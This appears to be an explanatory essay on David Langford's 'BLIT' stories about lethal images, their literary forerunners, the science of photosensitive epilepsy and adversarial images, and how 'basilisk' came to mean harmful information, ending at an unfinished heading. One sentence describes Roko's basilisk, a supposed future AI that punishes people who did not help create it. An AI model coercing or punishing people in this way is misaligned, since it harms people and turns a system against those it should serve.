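# The Langford basilisk: David Langford's "BLIT" and the idea of information that harms

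## What happens in "BLIT" and its sequels, and what was new in them?

A Langford basilisk is an imaginary picture that kills or injures anyone who looks at it. The British writer David Langford invented it for his 1988 short story "BLIT" and returned to it in three more stories over the next twelve years. The picture is physically harmless, but the viewer's brain breaks down while processing it. Other people later extended the word "basilisk" to any information that harms whoever takes it in, and "BLIT" is often credited with that wider idea too. Whether it deserves the credit depends on what the stories contain and what other writers had already done.

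The basilisk of myth is a reptile with a deadly glance. Langford groups it with Medusa and her sister Gorgons in his *Basilisks* entry for the SF Encyclopedia. In *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?*, a 1999 column for T3 magazine, he instead describes the creature as deadly to look at and mentions the traditional precaution of using a mirror. Only this second version fits the pictures in his stories, because they have no eyes.

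Langford was born in Newport, Wales, in 1953, took a physics degree at Oxford and worked from 1975 to 1980 as a weapons physicist at the Atomic Weapons Research Establishment in Aldermaston. He then made his living from writing, including parodies, reviews, columns for computer magazines, the science fiction newsletter *Ansible* and eventually the *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, of which he is a chief editor. According to *David Langford*, a profile by the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association, he has won a record 29 Hugo Awards from 55 nominations. He won most of them for his writing for and about fans, and only one for a short story, the last of his four about basilisks. Unlike most of his fiction, "BLIT" is not comic.

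### "BLIT"

"BLIT" appeared in issue 25 of the British magazine *Interzone* (September/October 1988), and Langford lists it in his *Langford Bibliography* under a "BLIT/infoterrorist" series. The title stands for Berryman Logical Image Technique ("Imaging" in the later stories), a method that the fictional AI researcher V. Berryman and his colleague C. M. Turner devise at a supercomputer facility called Cambridge IV. Characters also use "BLIT" for any picture the method produces. The earliest is the Parrot, which looks like the bird once it is blurred enough to be safe.

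Robbo, a terrorist, uses a stencil to spray-paint the Parrot on walls in a mostly Asian area. He protects himself with "shatter-goggles", which scramble his view of the street roughly as a kaleidoscope would. He doesn't need to know any mathematics or understand why the image works. The police catch him at the door of a gay pub, and four of them die from looking at his stencil.

The rest of the plot depends on the fact that nobody can safely inspect the weapon. At the station, Robbo overhears officers complaining that no law covers "brain hacking". A murder charge looks no more promising, because the prosecution would have to show that the stencil kills, and the only way to show it is for somebody to look at the stencil and die. The deaths of four policemen are some evidence, which a determined prosecutor might be able to use, but the officers don't expect to get anywhere. Robbo works out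 that he will probably leave with a fine for graffiti.

Instead he dies in his cell. He has seen the Parrot many times through the goggles, always in slivers and displaced outlines, and with nothing else to do he starts turning the pieces over in his mind and can't stop. He begs for alcohol to cloud his short-term memory, but the police see no medical reason to give him any. The goggles limited what he saw at each glance, but his memory kept whatever got through. His brain puts the fragments in order, and the reconstructed picture kills him just as a direct view would have, although nobody has shown him anything in the cell.

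Between the scenes with Robbo, Langford sets extracts from an official report marked "SECRET * BASILISK", the only place the word occurs in the story. One extract concerns a popular magazine that encouraged readers to draw a Fractal Star on their home computers. A fractal is a shape that reveals finer detail as it is magnified, and readers who zoomed in on certain regions of this one found BLITs, with catastrophic results. This is probably a greater obstacle to containing the images than Robbo is, because guarding every copy of the Parrot does not stop hobbyists from stumbling on related images in a published formula. The last extract reviews theories of why the patterns kill, which have not got far because the people who study BLITs keep dying from them. One of the theories borrows from Kurt Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof.

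### The three sequels

"What Happened at Cambridge IV" appeared in November 1990 in David V. Barrett's anthology *Digital Dreams*. It explains a "security breach" that the secret report in "BLIT" only mentions. The narrator, the facility's unnamed deputy director, is writing a suicide note. He is infatuated with Berryman, who is working on images that compel the brain's attention, and the laboratory faces repeated budget cuts, so he stages incidents to keep government money coming. During one of these, a fake act of sabotage, the fire-prevention system seals off a room with Ceri Turner inside. Turner, an American neurophysiologist, is recording her own unconscious neural activity at the time, and she dies there.

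Berryman takes Turner's recordings and tries to reproduce what the story calls the "electromagnetic signature of death". He succeeds without protective "scrambler glasses", which the department could never afford, and the deputy director finds him dead in his chair. Before looking at the screen himself, the unbalanced narrator picks targets and decoys from the state's security watchlist and posts them disks of the image data, hoping to start a terrorist movement. This is how the first lethal image gets out.

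The third piece, *comp.basilisk FAQ*, is very short. Langford wrote it for the "Futures" page of the scientific journal *Nature*, which printed it on 2 December 1999, and he revised it in June 2006. It imitates the list of frequently asked questions that regulars maintained for a newsgroup, a public discussion board on the early internet. It has no plot, and the reader infers what the world has become from ten dry answers.

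Pictures have gone from the net. Posting an image file to any newsgroup carries a mandatory death penalty in many countries. Putting one on a website requires a government licence that officials rarely grant, and anyone who sends something other than plain text loses their account. The people answering the questions admit they miss "the old, colourful web" and television. Langford doesn't explain why the ban covers every picture instead of just the lethal ones, but the reason seems to be that censors, like Robbo's captors, can't sort dangerous images from safe ones by looking at them.

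Secrecy has not stopped the research either. The Parrot is now called B-1. The Lawrence Livermore Laboratory soon generated B-2, MIT "disastrously" followed with B-3, and the numbering has reached at least B-756. The old trick of using a mirror is generally useless against the new basilisks, and B-756 kills only in its mirrored or its unmirrored form, depending on which half of the victim's brain is dominant. Some of the comedy comes from careful people on the newsgroup trying to discuss a subject they must not describe. They confirm that the Mandelbrot set, a famous fractal, contains two families of basilisks at symmetrical positions, under extreme magnification. They won't say where, but even this much would help someone searching for them.

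The newsgroup's regulars have only hearsay about how it began. They believe that Berryman and most of the staff at Cambridge IV died, and that copies of the Parrot then leaked. In the deputy director's account, he posted it deliberately. The authorities have suppressed nearly everything about the incident, apparently including how the images got out. In the FAQ, "basilisk", previously a stamp on a secret file, has become a common noun that ordinary people in this world use every day.

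"Different Kinds of Darkness" came out in *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* in January 2000 and won the 2001 Hugo Award for Best Short Story. The online magazine *Lightspeed* reprinted it in May 2012. The story's hero, a schoolboy named Jonathan, knows two kinds of darkness. A torch can light up the ordinary kind. The other kind is solid black, fills every window and starts at the school door, and adults can evidently see through it. His friend Julie finds that if she holds a mirror just inside a patch of it and points a torch at where the mirror must be, the beam bounces back out, which shows that light passes through this darkness even though the children can't see through it.

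The children work out that biochips in their optic nerves blot out any place where a BLIT might be hanging, and their headmistress confirms it. An activist once broke into a BBC studio and held the Parrot up to live cameras, killing millions, and terrorists who call themselves Deep Greens can continue the attacks with a photocopier. Parents agreed to the chips on their children's behalf. The school also uses the chips to black out corridors where it doesn't want pupils to go. As far as the children can tell, the Deep Greens are fighting against biochips and "control systems", so the defence against their attacks has given them a motive for more.

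Teachers explain all this only to older pupils. Jonathan and his friends, who haven't been told, have formed a secret society, the Shudder Club, around a strange picture that one of them found in the school photocopier. Members stare at it for as long as they can bear. Five seconds earns full membership, Jonathan manages a little over ten, and Khalid, the founder, eventually reaches twenty. The picture is the Trembler, a lesser BLIT that causes convulsions. Some governments put it on posters for riot control, and the school shows it to leavers for two seconds, with medical staff present. The club's last meeting ends when Harry, a new boy with borderline epilepsy, goes rigid and has a fit.

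That same afternoon somebody pins the Parrot to the outside of the school door. The chips black out the street, but the door opens inwards and brings the paper into a hallway the children can see. The caretaker glances at it and dies. Jonathan grabs the sheet and crumples it, but he has already seen it, and he later wakes up in the sickroom. Mr Whitcutt, the maths teacher, attributes Jonathan's survival to "a sort of vaccination process" and says the authorities would never have dared to try it on purpose.

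One boy surviving one short look is weak evidence that the treatment works, even within the story, and Harry's fit is a reason not to give it to everyone. Robbo's death seems to suggest that such training is dangerous, since repeated, weakened exposure killed him. Langford doesn't address the conflict, but the two cases are compatible if the effect depends on which image a person practises on. Robbo was accumulating pieces of the Parrot itself, while Jonathan had trained on a different, milder image.

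### Deadly information before 1988

Langford has never claimed to have thought of this first. Question four in the FAQ is "Is it true that science fiction authors predicted basilisks?", and the answer is "Yes and no", followed by a list of titles. His encyclopedia entry covers dozens more and describes his own contribution as "mildly influential in sf circles". An author has little to gain by advertising his predecessors, so these long lists are evidence against any claim that he invented the theme. They don't show what he had in mind in 1988, though. In a 2012 interview, *Author Spotlight*, Andrew Liptak brought up Monty Python's deadly joke, and Langford replied that he had noticed the resemblance only later. He traced the idea to Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and its image of a recording whose vibrations destroy the machine that plays it.

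The idea that merely seeing or hearing something can hurt you is far older than science fiction. Horror writers had long relied on sights too dreadful to survive. Oliver Wendell Holmes published comic verse about a nearly fatal joke in 1830, and in 1889 Ambrose Bierce wrote of a story that kills its readers. Science fiction writers mostly replaced the ghost with an alien. In Fred Hoyle's *The Black Cloud* (1957), an intelligent gas cloud lets scientists download what it knows, and the overload kills them. In Piers Anthony's *Macroscope* (1969), the "Destroyer sequence" is a transmission from deep space that starts as a visual lesson in symbolic logic and builds to concepts that destroy any mind intelligent enough to follow them. Both depend on a superior sender, and both spare people who pay no attention. The Destroyer also requires its victims to understand it, whereas the Parrot, the image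 in "BLIT", does not.

J. B. Priestley's *The Shapes of Sleep* (1962) imagines man-made shapes, for use in advertising, that compel particular emotions in people who see them. Langford calls it "a remarkable near-miss". The shapes manipulate people but don't kill them. In William Gibson's fiction of the 1980s, human companies use "black ice" that does kill, but only hackers who have wired their nervous systems into the network. The joke in the first episode of *Monty Python's Flying Circus*, from October 1969 (the same month as *Macroscope*), is in some ways closer to the Parrot than any of these. It needs no implant or alien, it kills soldiers, and anyone who can repeat a sentence can pass it on. But the sketch spends little time on the consequences.

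The strongest challenge to the originality of "BLIT" is Christopher Cherniak's "The Riddle of the Universe and Its Solution" (1978), in which a "Riddle" sends people into comas. No one can isolate the Riddle from the data that contains it, because identifying it is always fatal. Cherniak tentatively explains it as "the Gödel sentence for the human Turing machine", meaning an input that a human mind cannot safely process. His story thus contains both the theory in "BLIT" and the evidence that nobody can examine, ten years earlier. It also appears in *The Mind's I*, a 1981 anthology that Hofstadter co-edited. Langford acknowledges the likeness in his encyclopedia entry, but when he describes how he came to write "BLIT", in the T3 column and the Liptak interview, he mentions only Hofstadter's own book.

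Langford therefore combined existing ideas more than he invented new ones. His weapon is a flat picture on an ordinary surface. It works on anyone who can see, without an implant, an alien broadcast or any effort to understand it, and a man who knows nothing about the mathematics can reproduce it with a stencil. Hoyle's scientists, Anthony's geniuses and Gibson's hackers all went looking for something and were overwhelmed by what they found, whereas Robbo's intended victims are people who live on the street he has chosen. A weapon this easy to reproduce and this indiscriminate becomes a problem for police officers, internet moderators and schoolteachers, whom Langford went on to write about.

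Even the harmful picture on a wall has forerunners. In A. E. van Vogt's *The War Against the Rull*, which began as magazine stories in 1940, aliens fight with simple line patterns that plant hypnotic commands in whoever sees them. Philip E. High echoed the idea in *Speaking of Dinosaurs* (1974) with chalk marks that cause convulsions, which seem much like the effects of the Trembler. The Parrot differs from both writers' patterns in that it stops the brain outright.

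## How is an image supposed to crash a mind, and could one exist?

Langford got the idea for the Parrot's fatal effect by combining Hofstadter's account of Gödel's theorem with what he had read about the imperfections of pattern-recognition software. In *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?* he recalls that the two came together "in a blaze of implausibility", so he wasn't proposing a serious theory. The reasoning is still worth testing, because part of it holds even if Gödel's theorem is irrelevant.

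### From a record player to the optic nerve

*Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) introduces the theorem with a comic dialogue. A Crab owns a record player that he believes can reproduce any sound. A Tortoise brings him a record called "I Cannot Be Played on Record Player 1", and its vibrations shake the machine to pieces. The Crab buys a better player, and the Tortoise makes a new record that destroys it too. Only a crude machine is safe, because it can't reproduce the destructive sounds accurately. Langford told Liptak that this started him thinking about "images that the human optical software can't process".

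Langford chose vision because the eye delivers a rather poor picture, which the brain has to process heavily. Perhaps an image could slip through that processing like a Trojan horse, a program that looks harmless but does damage once it is running. The fictional scientists call such an image "Godelian shock input", data that doesn't fit the brain's way of representing things.

In *comp.basilisk FAQ* the newsgroup's regulars summarise an article by Berryman. With the steps separated, his argument goes roughly like this:

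1. The human mind is a formal, deterministic computing system.
2. By a variant of Gödel's theorem, every such system has some input that crashes it.
3. For a mind, that input is a thought it is incapable of thinking, and Berryman's technique turns the thought into a picture.
4. The optic nerves can't refuse a picture, so anyone who sees it takes the thought in.
5. The crash stops the brain.

The scientists in "BLIT" are less certain. Their secret report includes the Gödelian theory, in which the picture contains an implicit program that a human brain can't safely run, but it also suggests that the pattern makes the brain produce "memotoxins", chemicals that then poison it. The chemical theory is a guess about physiology and doesn't depend on logic.

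### What Gödel and Turing proved

A formal system is a set of starting assumptions, called axioms, with fixed rules for deriving further statements from them. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, shows that for every formal system meeting three conditions, there is a statement about whole numbers that the system can neither prove nor disprove. The system must be consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its opposite. It must be strong enough to do ordinary arithmetic. And a computer must be able, in principle, to list everything the system proves.

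Gödel constructed a statement that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". If the system proved it, the statement would be false. A system that proves only truths therefore can't prove it, which makes the statement true.

A formal system keeps working even though it can't prove or disprove its Gödel statement. A computer printing the system's theorems one after another, forever, would eventually print every theorem, but never Gödel's statement or its negation. Mathematicians can add the missing statement as a new axiom, but the enlarged system will have an undecidable statement of its own. In Hofstadter's dialogue, the wrecked record player is a comic stand-in for a sound it can't reproduce. Gödel ruled out the mathematical equivalent of the Crab's perfect record player, but mathematicians could keep using the systems they had.

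A contradiction would be closer to a crash, because the usual rules of logic let you derive any statement from one. But Gödel's theorem is about systems without contradictions, so you can't get one from it.

The schoolteacher in "Different Kinds of Darkness" also invokes the mathematician Alan Turing when he tells his class that every computer has certain problems that "will crash it and stop it dead". In 1936 Turing showed that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. This doesn't imply that every program has an input that will crash it.

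Some programs are so simple that anyone who reads them can see that no picture will keep them from stopping. One example is a program that accepts a picture, prints the word "seen" and stops. This is consistent with Turing's theorem, which rules out only a method that can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

Langford's defenders could reply that a mind is far more flexible than that. A universal computer is flexible because it runs any program it receives, and it will run forever if that program loops endlessly. But people don't carry out every instruction they see. Someone who reads "count upwards and never stop" gets bored or hungry and does something else. Even if an image trapped the visual system in a loop, it wouldn't obviously kill the viewer, since the brainstem controls breathing and would presumably keep working.

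Data that the brain can't fit together is easy to find. The Penrose triangle is a drawing of three straight beams that seem to meet at right angles, which no ordinary solid triangle could do. Each corner looks reasonable but the whole doesn't, and people who look at it are merely puzzled. This is only one sort of incompatible image, but it is the sort of contradiction that ought to cause trouble if Berryman were right.

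A more modest claim is still possible, that human vision might happen to have a weak point some picture can reach. Software usually crashes for a similar reason, because a programmer failed to allow for some unusual input. Peter Watts uses the same idea in his novel *Blindsight* (2006), where, according to the SF Encyclopedia, vampires have a neural defect called the "Crucifix Glitch" that gives them epileptic fits when they see lines crossing at right angles. Finding out whether people have a similar defect would require studying people, because no theorem settles the question.

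### Photosensitive epilepsy

In people with photosensitive epilepsy, flashing lights or certain patterns set off seizures. Jordan and Vanderheiden (2024), in *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy*, cite the usual estimate that it affects 1 person in 4,000. *Seizure triggered by flicker electroretinogram in a patient* gives a lower figure of about 1 in 10,000, with 1 in 4,000 applying only to people aged 5 to 24. A larger group, estimated at 0.3% to 8% of the population, shows an abnormal response to flashes on an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Not everyone in this group has photosensitive epilepsy.

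According to Jordan and Vanderheiden, the stimulus has to make a large enough group of neurons in the visual cortex fire rhythmically and in step. This has little in common with an unthinkable thought. A bigger flashing area carries more risk because it involves more of the cortex. Most brains seem able to stop this synchrony from spreading, but that protection may be impaired in photosensitive people. Typical patients react to between 10 and 30 flashes a second, according to *The human photosensitive epilepsy model for clinical proof‐of‐principle trials*, though some react to anything from 2 to 60.

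A still image can do harm. *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress* reports that many patients are also at risk from repetitive patterns, especially stripes. The worst stripes are bright, high in contrast and evenly spaced, with about three pairs of dark and light stripes per degree of the visual field, or per centimetre on a page 57 centimetres away. A large sheet of them is the closest real thing to a Langford basilisk, because it is a still picture that can disable someone who sees it. It most resembles the Trembler, which Langford describes as a swirling black-and-white pattern like an Op Art design, though the Trembler brings down whole crowds.

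Even Robbo's death from remembering the Parrot has a faint parallel. Jordan and Vanderheiden mention a report of one person who could have a response just from imagining flashes, though nothing suggests the imagined flashes were lethal.

People can have this vulnerability without knowing it. *Seizure triggered by flicker electroretinogram in a patient* describes someone with no known history of epilepsy who had a seizure during a routine test of the retina, which uses 30 flashes a second. The paper identifies only one earlier report of the kind, about a man of 34. *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* (Gasparini, Dainelli and colleagues, 2025) describes two unrelated girls, aged 9 and 10, who had prolonged absence seizures, in which a person briefly loses awareness, because of a popular pen with a flashing red light.

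### The Pokémon broadcast

In December 1997 an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* sent 685 Japanese children to hospital. Investigators traced the cause to a sequence in which large areas of the screen flashed between red and blue 12 times a second. The two colours were fairly close in brightness, and regulators later added red flashes to the risk factors in their guidelines.

Not all the children who felt ill had seizures. An official report found that more than 10% of viewers had symptoms, including headaches and dizziness, hundreds of times the usual rate of photosensitive epilepsy. In *Pokémon Contagion*, Radford and Bartholomew (2001) argued that much of the wider reaction was mass hysteria, in which children fell ill because they had heard that others were ill.

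More people sought medical help after news programmes reported the story that evening. But the programmes also replayed the clip, so we can't tell from the timing whether the flashes or the alarming news caused these viewers' symptoms. The most likely explanation is that some children had real photosensitive seizures and that anxiety contributed to many of the milder complaints. If so, the broadcast harmed people both through the light itself and through what they believed about it. Only the harm from the light resembles that of the Parrot, which kills people who have never heard of it.

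### Attacks, defences and the law

People have also used flashing images as weapons. In 2008 attackers posted flashing animations on forums run by the Epilepsy Foundation, an American charity. Others used Twitter to target the same charity's followers in 2019 and the British Epilepsy Society in 2020. The journalist Kurt Eichenwald had a seizure after opening a Twitter message that contained a threat and a flashing image. Looking away is not a dependable defence because, as Jordan and Vanderheiden point out, people take at least 160 milliseconds to react to something they see, and a video at 60 frames a second can show nine frames in that time. This makes Berryman's claim that the optic nerves can't block a picture the most realistic step in his argument.

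*Reflex Epilepsy* notes that stimulating both eyes at once makes a seizure more likely, so covering one eye helps. Robbo's goggles work on a similar principle.

The police in "BLIT" had no law against "brain hacking". Britain now has a narrow one in section 183 of the Online Safety Act 2023, known as Zach's Law, which makes it an offence to send or post flashing content with intent to harm a person with epilepsy. It would not cover Robbo's stencil, which doesn't flash and harms people whether or not they have epilepsy.

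The larger difference is that experts can safely measure a flashing video, but nobody can safely test Robbo's stencil. The guidelines limit how often a video flashes, how much its brightness or colour changes and how much of the screen is involved. Software has been able to check these things since 2001, so no vulnerable person has to watch. Regulators have therefore been able to restrict dangerous sequences without the ban on pictures that governments impose in the FAQ.

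One model of the British guidelines estimated that, among people who would respond to the strongest possible flicker on a 60-inch television, only 0.1% would still be at risk from material that complied. The modellers assumed that the risk factors act independently, which experiments have hardly tested. Broadcasting rules also don't cover everything children now look at. Gómez-Galán, Marchese and Vetri (2026), in *Pediatric epilepsy in the screen society*, point to virtual-reality headsets and LED building fronts, and say that good prospective data on screen exposure and seizures in children are still missing.

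### Images that change what people see

Other images affect nearly everyone, but not dangerously. In 1965 the psychologist Celeste McCollough had people look alternately at vertical black stripes on orange and horizontal black stripes on blue. After a few minutes, vertical black-and-white stripes looked blue-green to them and horizontal ones looked orange. Jones and Holding (1975), in *Extremely Long-Term Persistence of the McCollough Effect*, still found this effect nearly three months after 15 minutes of viewing.

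The McCollough effect shows that an ordinary pattern can leave a lasting mark on a healthy visual system, but the mark is a faint tint on certain stripes and takes minutes of looking to produce. The Parrot would have to be more serious than photosensitive seizures, which are rare, and more common than the McCollough effect, which is trivial.

Langford's interest in faulty pattern recognition has held up better than his use of Gödel. Small, carefully calculated changes to a picture can make a computer-vision program mistake a school bus for an ostrich. Researchers call a picture altered this way an adversarial image, and several groups have tested whether such images also mislead people.

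Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered pictures in ways that fooled many different programs at once. They showed the pictures to volunteers for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and asked them to choose between two labels. The volunteers made more mistakes with the altered pictures than with the originals or with control versions, in which the researchers had turned the same alteration upside down. The added clutter alone therefore doesn't explain the errors. The very short viewing time limits the finding, since people with longer to look can correct a first impression.

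In *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit. Volunteers saw two almost identical versions of a photograph and had to say which looked more like, for example, a cat, even if the photograph showed no cat. They tended to choose the version that the researchers had altered to make a program classify it as a cat, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The preference was reliable but slight, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

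Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) produced stronger effects in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. They trained artificial neural networks to resist adversarial changes, then used them to design fairly small alterations to images. These greatly changed which category people reported seeing, and could steer the answer towards a category chosen in advance. Such alterations often look like faint traces of the new object, so part of the effect is probably just people noticing what is there.

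All three experiments measured how people label pictures, and mistaking a dog for a cat does not stop a person's mind from working. The results make it more plausible that a computer could help design images that influence people, but they give no reason to expect that a stronger version of such an image would kill anyone.

### How would anyone find one?

There is also the practical objection that an image fatal to everyone who sees it should kill its discoverer, who then couldn't tell anybody about it. Langford accepts this, and Berryman does die, but his image is also a file, which other people can copy without looking at it. The objection therefore doesn't show that a basilisk is impossible, or even that it would stay secret, since colleagues who found the discoverer dead in front of a monitor could probably work out what had happened.

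Such an image would be difficult to find. Designers normally improve something by testing changes and keeping the ones that help. Doctors can study photosensitivity this way because the response comes in degrees. *The human photosensitive epilepsy model for clinical proof‐of‐principle trials* notes that careful testers can produce the abnormal EEG response repeatedly without causing a full convulsion. If a picture did nothing measurable until it killed, each successful test would kill someone and the failures would teach the designer very little. Berryman avoids the problem only because he knows from Turner's recordings what to aim for.

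Nobody could rule out a basilisk by inspecting every possible picture. A grid of 100 by 100 black or white squares allows 2<sup>10,000</sup> different images, a number with more than 3,000 digits. But the Parrot works even as stencilled graffiti seen from different distances and angles. An image that still works when distorted that much must have an immense number of near-copies that are also lethal, and nobody is known to have come across one in centuries of painting, printing and television.

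## How did "basilisk" become a word for dangerous information?

In "BLIT", Langford uses "basilisk" only as a secrecy marking, not yet as a name for his lethal pictures. The 1990 sequel probably didn't change this, since he filed it in his *Langford Bibliography* under "BLIT/infoterrorist", like the first story. Another writer seems to have turned the marking into a name for the pictures.

The earliest clear case is Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994). As Langford recounts in *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?*, a character who thinks spies may be monitoring her computer terminal tries to scare them off by typing that she is about to display "the Langford Mind-Erasing Fractal Basilisk". The warning could work even if she had no such picture, as long as the spies believed her. A year later, the computer game *Frontier: First Encounters* carried fictional news reports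 about the "Langford Basilisk", a fractal that kills anyone who views it and that home computers have become powerful enough to generate.

Some lists of basilisks in fiction include Gregory Benford's *Great Sky River* (1987), in which machines kill people or hack their minds. The novel came out a year before "BLIT" and may well be an earlier example of the theme. But people now apply the word "basilisk" to older books too, so the novel's inclusion isn't evidence that Benford used it. Langford doesn't mention the novel in his long encyclopedia entry on the subject.

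Writers used other names for years. Ken MacLeod wrote of "the Langford visual hack" in *The Cassini Division* (1998). His heroine believes such an image is impossible and calls the hack "a viral meme in its own right". To her it is an old joke that has wasted resources for centuries because people keep guarding against it just in case. If she is right, the idea of a basilisk does a little harm even though no basilisk exists. Langford also lists Charles Stross's "Langford fractals", from a story that became part of *Accelerando* (2005), and his "Langford Death Parrot", from *The Fuller Memorandum* (2010).

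Langford was no more consistent himself. In the 1999 column he wrote of "BLIT images" and "deadly fractal cockatrices", the cockatrice being a close relative of the basilisk. That December, in *comp.basilisk FAQ*, he settled on "basilisk" as the everyday word. The FAQ explains the name by describing a reptile that turns people to stone, a power usually attributed to Medusa. The order of publication suggests that Langford may have taken the noun back from Egan, who presumably got it from the marking in "BLIT", but either writer could have taken it from the myth.

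By the late 2000s, writers could use the word without Langford's name in front of it. *Eclipse Phase*, a role-playing game published in 2009, has "basilisk hacks" that attack the mind of anyone who perceives them. The game is about transhumans, people who have used technology to alter their bodies and minds, and its use of the word is the closest known to a transhumanist one before July 2010. Egan, MacLeod and Stross also wrote about copied and altered minds and probably had many transhumanist readers, who could easily have picked up the word from them.

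Some later fiction uses the same idea under a different name. On the SCP Wiki, where volunteers write stories about a secret organisation that locks up dangerous anomalies, a "Berryman-Langford memetic kill agent" protects a file by killing unauthorised readers. In "Plaything", a 2025 episode of *Black Mirror*, a similar attack takes over computers as well as human brains.

### From pictures to information

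In nearly all these works a basilisk is something the victim perceives, usually a picture. But the word could easily widen to mean dangerous information in general, because Langford had long described his pictures as information. The label "infoterrorist" implies this, his 1999 column opens with "Information that kills", and the regulars in the FAQ trace a tradition of "unthinkable information that cracks the mind".

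In July 2010 a user called Roko argued on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, that a future AI might punish people who knew it could exist and did not help to create it. The argument became known as a basilisk because hearing it would supposedly put people at risk. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* defines a basilisk, in this context, as "any information that harms or endangers the people who hear it". There is no clear evidence that anyone on the forum used the word for arguments before then.

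Langford separately extended the word to things other than pictures. He told Liptak that the critic John Clute had urged him to write an SF Encyclopedia entry on harmful sights and sounds, and he titled it "Basilisks". In it he calls Bierce's deadly story "an early text basilisk" and includes Victor Contoski's "Von Goom's Gambit" (1966), about a chess opening that damages the sanity of opponents and spectators.

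### Bostrom's typology

People who discuss dangerous knowledge also use a more formal term, "information hazard", often shortened to "infohazard". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, used it in a draft of *Information Hazards* that was online by December 2009, so the term is older than Roko's post. He published the finished paper in the *Review of Contemporary Philosophy* in 2011. A LessWrong reference page by Bloom and Alex_Altair, also titled *Information Hazards*, dates the coinage to that year.

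Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He leaves out false information because many of its harms are obvious, as when someone believes that a carcinogenic drug is safe. He also leaves out harm done by giving orders, as when a dictator says "Invade that country!"

He classifies the hazards twice, first by how the information travels:

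- **Data hazard:** specific details create the risk, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- **Idea hazard:** a general idea is enough. A capable physicist who hears that fission could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest, and a successful test by somebody else shows that the effort is worthwhile.
- **Attention hazard:** the information is already public, but someone draws attention to it. An attacker has countless methods to choose from, and a debate about defending against viruses may tell him which to try.
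- **Template hazard:** people copy an example, such as a bad role model, sometimes without noticing.
- **Signaling hazard:** what people say or do gives away something about them. Serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts crackpots because they don't want to look like crackpots.
- **Evocation hazard:** the manner of presentation does the damage. A vivid description can set off mental processes that a dry account of the same event would not.

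His other classification goes by the effect of the information. It has six main classes, most of which he divides further.

| Class | How the harm comes about | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial risks | Information strengthens a rival, or weakens its holder against one | A burglar learns where the money is and when the owner will be home |
| Risks to social organisation and markets | Information upsets shared expectations, or ignorance that an arrangement relies on | People learn their genetic risks, insurers can't, and the market for health insurance collapses |
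| Risks of irrationality and error | Information acts on people's biases, false beliefs or mental quirks | A recovering alcoholic reads a vivid account of a fine wine |
| Risks to valuable states and activities | Information causes distress or spoils something worth having | A dying mother hears that her son has been killed in a war |
| Risks from information technology systems | A computer system malfunctions, or works properly for a bad purpose | A future dictator searches everyone's old emails |
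| Risks from development | Growing knowledge makes dangerous new capabilities possible | Basic physics leads to nuclear weapons |

Two of the subdivisions matter most for basilisks. A neuropsychological hazard is a risk that information will harm people's minds because of how human brains are structured. Bostrom lists it under irrationality and error. A mind with a more "idealized" design would not be harmed in the same way. Bostrom notes that too much knowledge can impair some kinds of memory, and speculates that some mental illnesses may arise when parts of the brain that ought to work separately pass information to each other.

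A commitment hazard is an adversarial risk that arises when learning something would weaken a person's ability to commit credibly to a course of action. Blackmail is the simplest case. A blackmailer has to make the target believe that he holds damaging information and could release it, so he has no hold over her until she gets his message.

The game of chicken works in a similar way. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. If one of them puts on a blindfold, she can't judge the distance between the cars, so she can't reliably swerve at the last moment. A rational opponent who realises this will swerve first. The blindfolded driver wins because she doesn't know the distance, and she would lose that advantage if she learned it.

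Bostrom doesn't conclude that people should suppress hazardous information. "Clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire", he writes, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the secret is valuable and look into it harder. His example is *Spycatcher*, Peter Wright's "rather dull" book, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. But he also warns that discussing an idea can be harmful even when it is already public.

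He thinks the best response is often to do nothing, because the benefits of information are so large. In other cases he suggests doing less of certain kinds of research, choosing a better format, or giving people more information when the danger comes from partial knowledge. He adds that secrecy has often served the people who keep the secrets. The paper ends without choosing between stricter control of research and a firm commitment to free inquiry.

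### What Bostrom owes to Langford

Bostrom doesn't mention or cite Langford, or use the word "basilisk". The only possible link is in his paragraph on neuropsychological hazards, where he mentions the "motif of harmful sensation", a recurring idea in literature and mythology, and gives Medusa and the evil eye as examples. The same passage is in the 2009 draft.

The phrase was also the title of a Wikipedia article, which editors later deleted. Langford told Liptak that their reason was "original research", Wikipedia's term for material that contributors produce themselves instead of taking from published sources. The website Jahsonic (2005) quoted the article in January of that year, so it predates Bostrom's draft. A 2007 copy of Wikipedia's *Motif of harmful sensation* lists "BLIT" and all three sequels, and gives "basilisks" as the colloquial name for the images.

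Bostrom had very probably read some version of this article. In both texts the victim suffers harm "merely by experiencing what should normally be a benign sensation". Both then give photosensitive epilepsy as a real example and refer to the *Pokémon* episode by its Japanese title, *Dennō Senshi Porygon*. The two texts could share a source, but that is less likely if Wikipedia's contributors put the subject together themselves.

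So Bostrom may have seen Langford's name, but if he did, it was in a list that also includes Lot's wife, the Sirens and a cartoon about a chair too comfortable to leave. The passage is a couple of sentences and a footnote, and without it the definition and almost all of the typology would be unchanged. Most of his examples come from military strategy, economics and psychology. For the older theme of forbidden knowledge, he cites a 1996 book by Roger Shattuck, and the draft opens with a line from Ecclesiastes about knowledge increasing sorrow. Langford was not the source of the concept and was at most a minor, indirect influence on one category.

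### Is the Parrot an information hazard?

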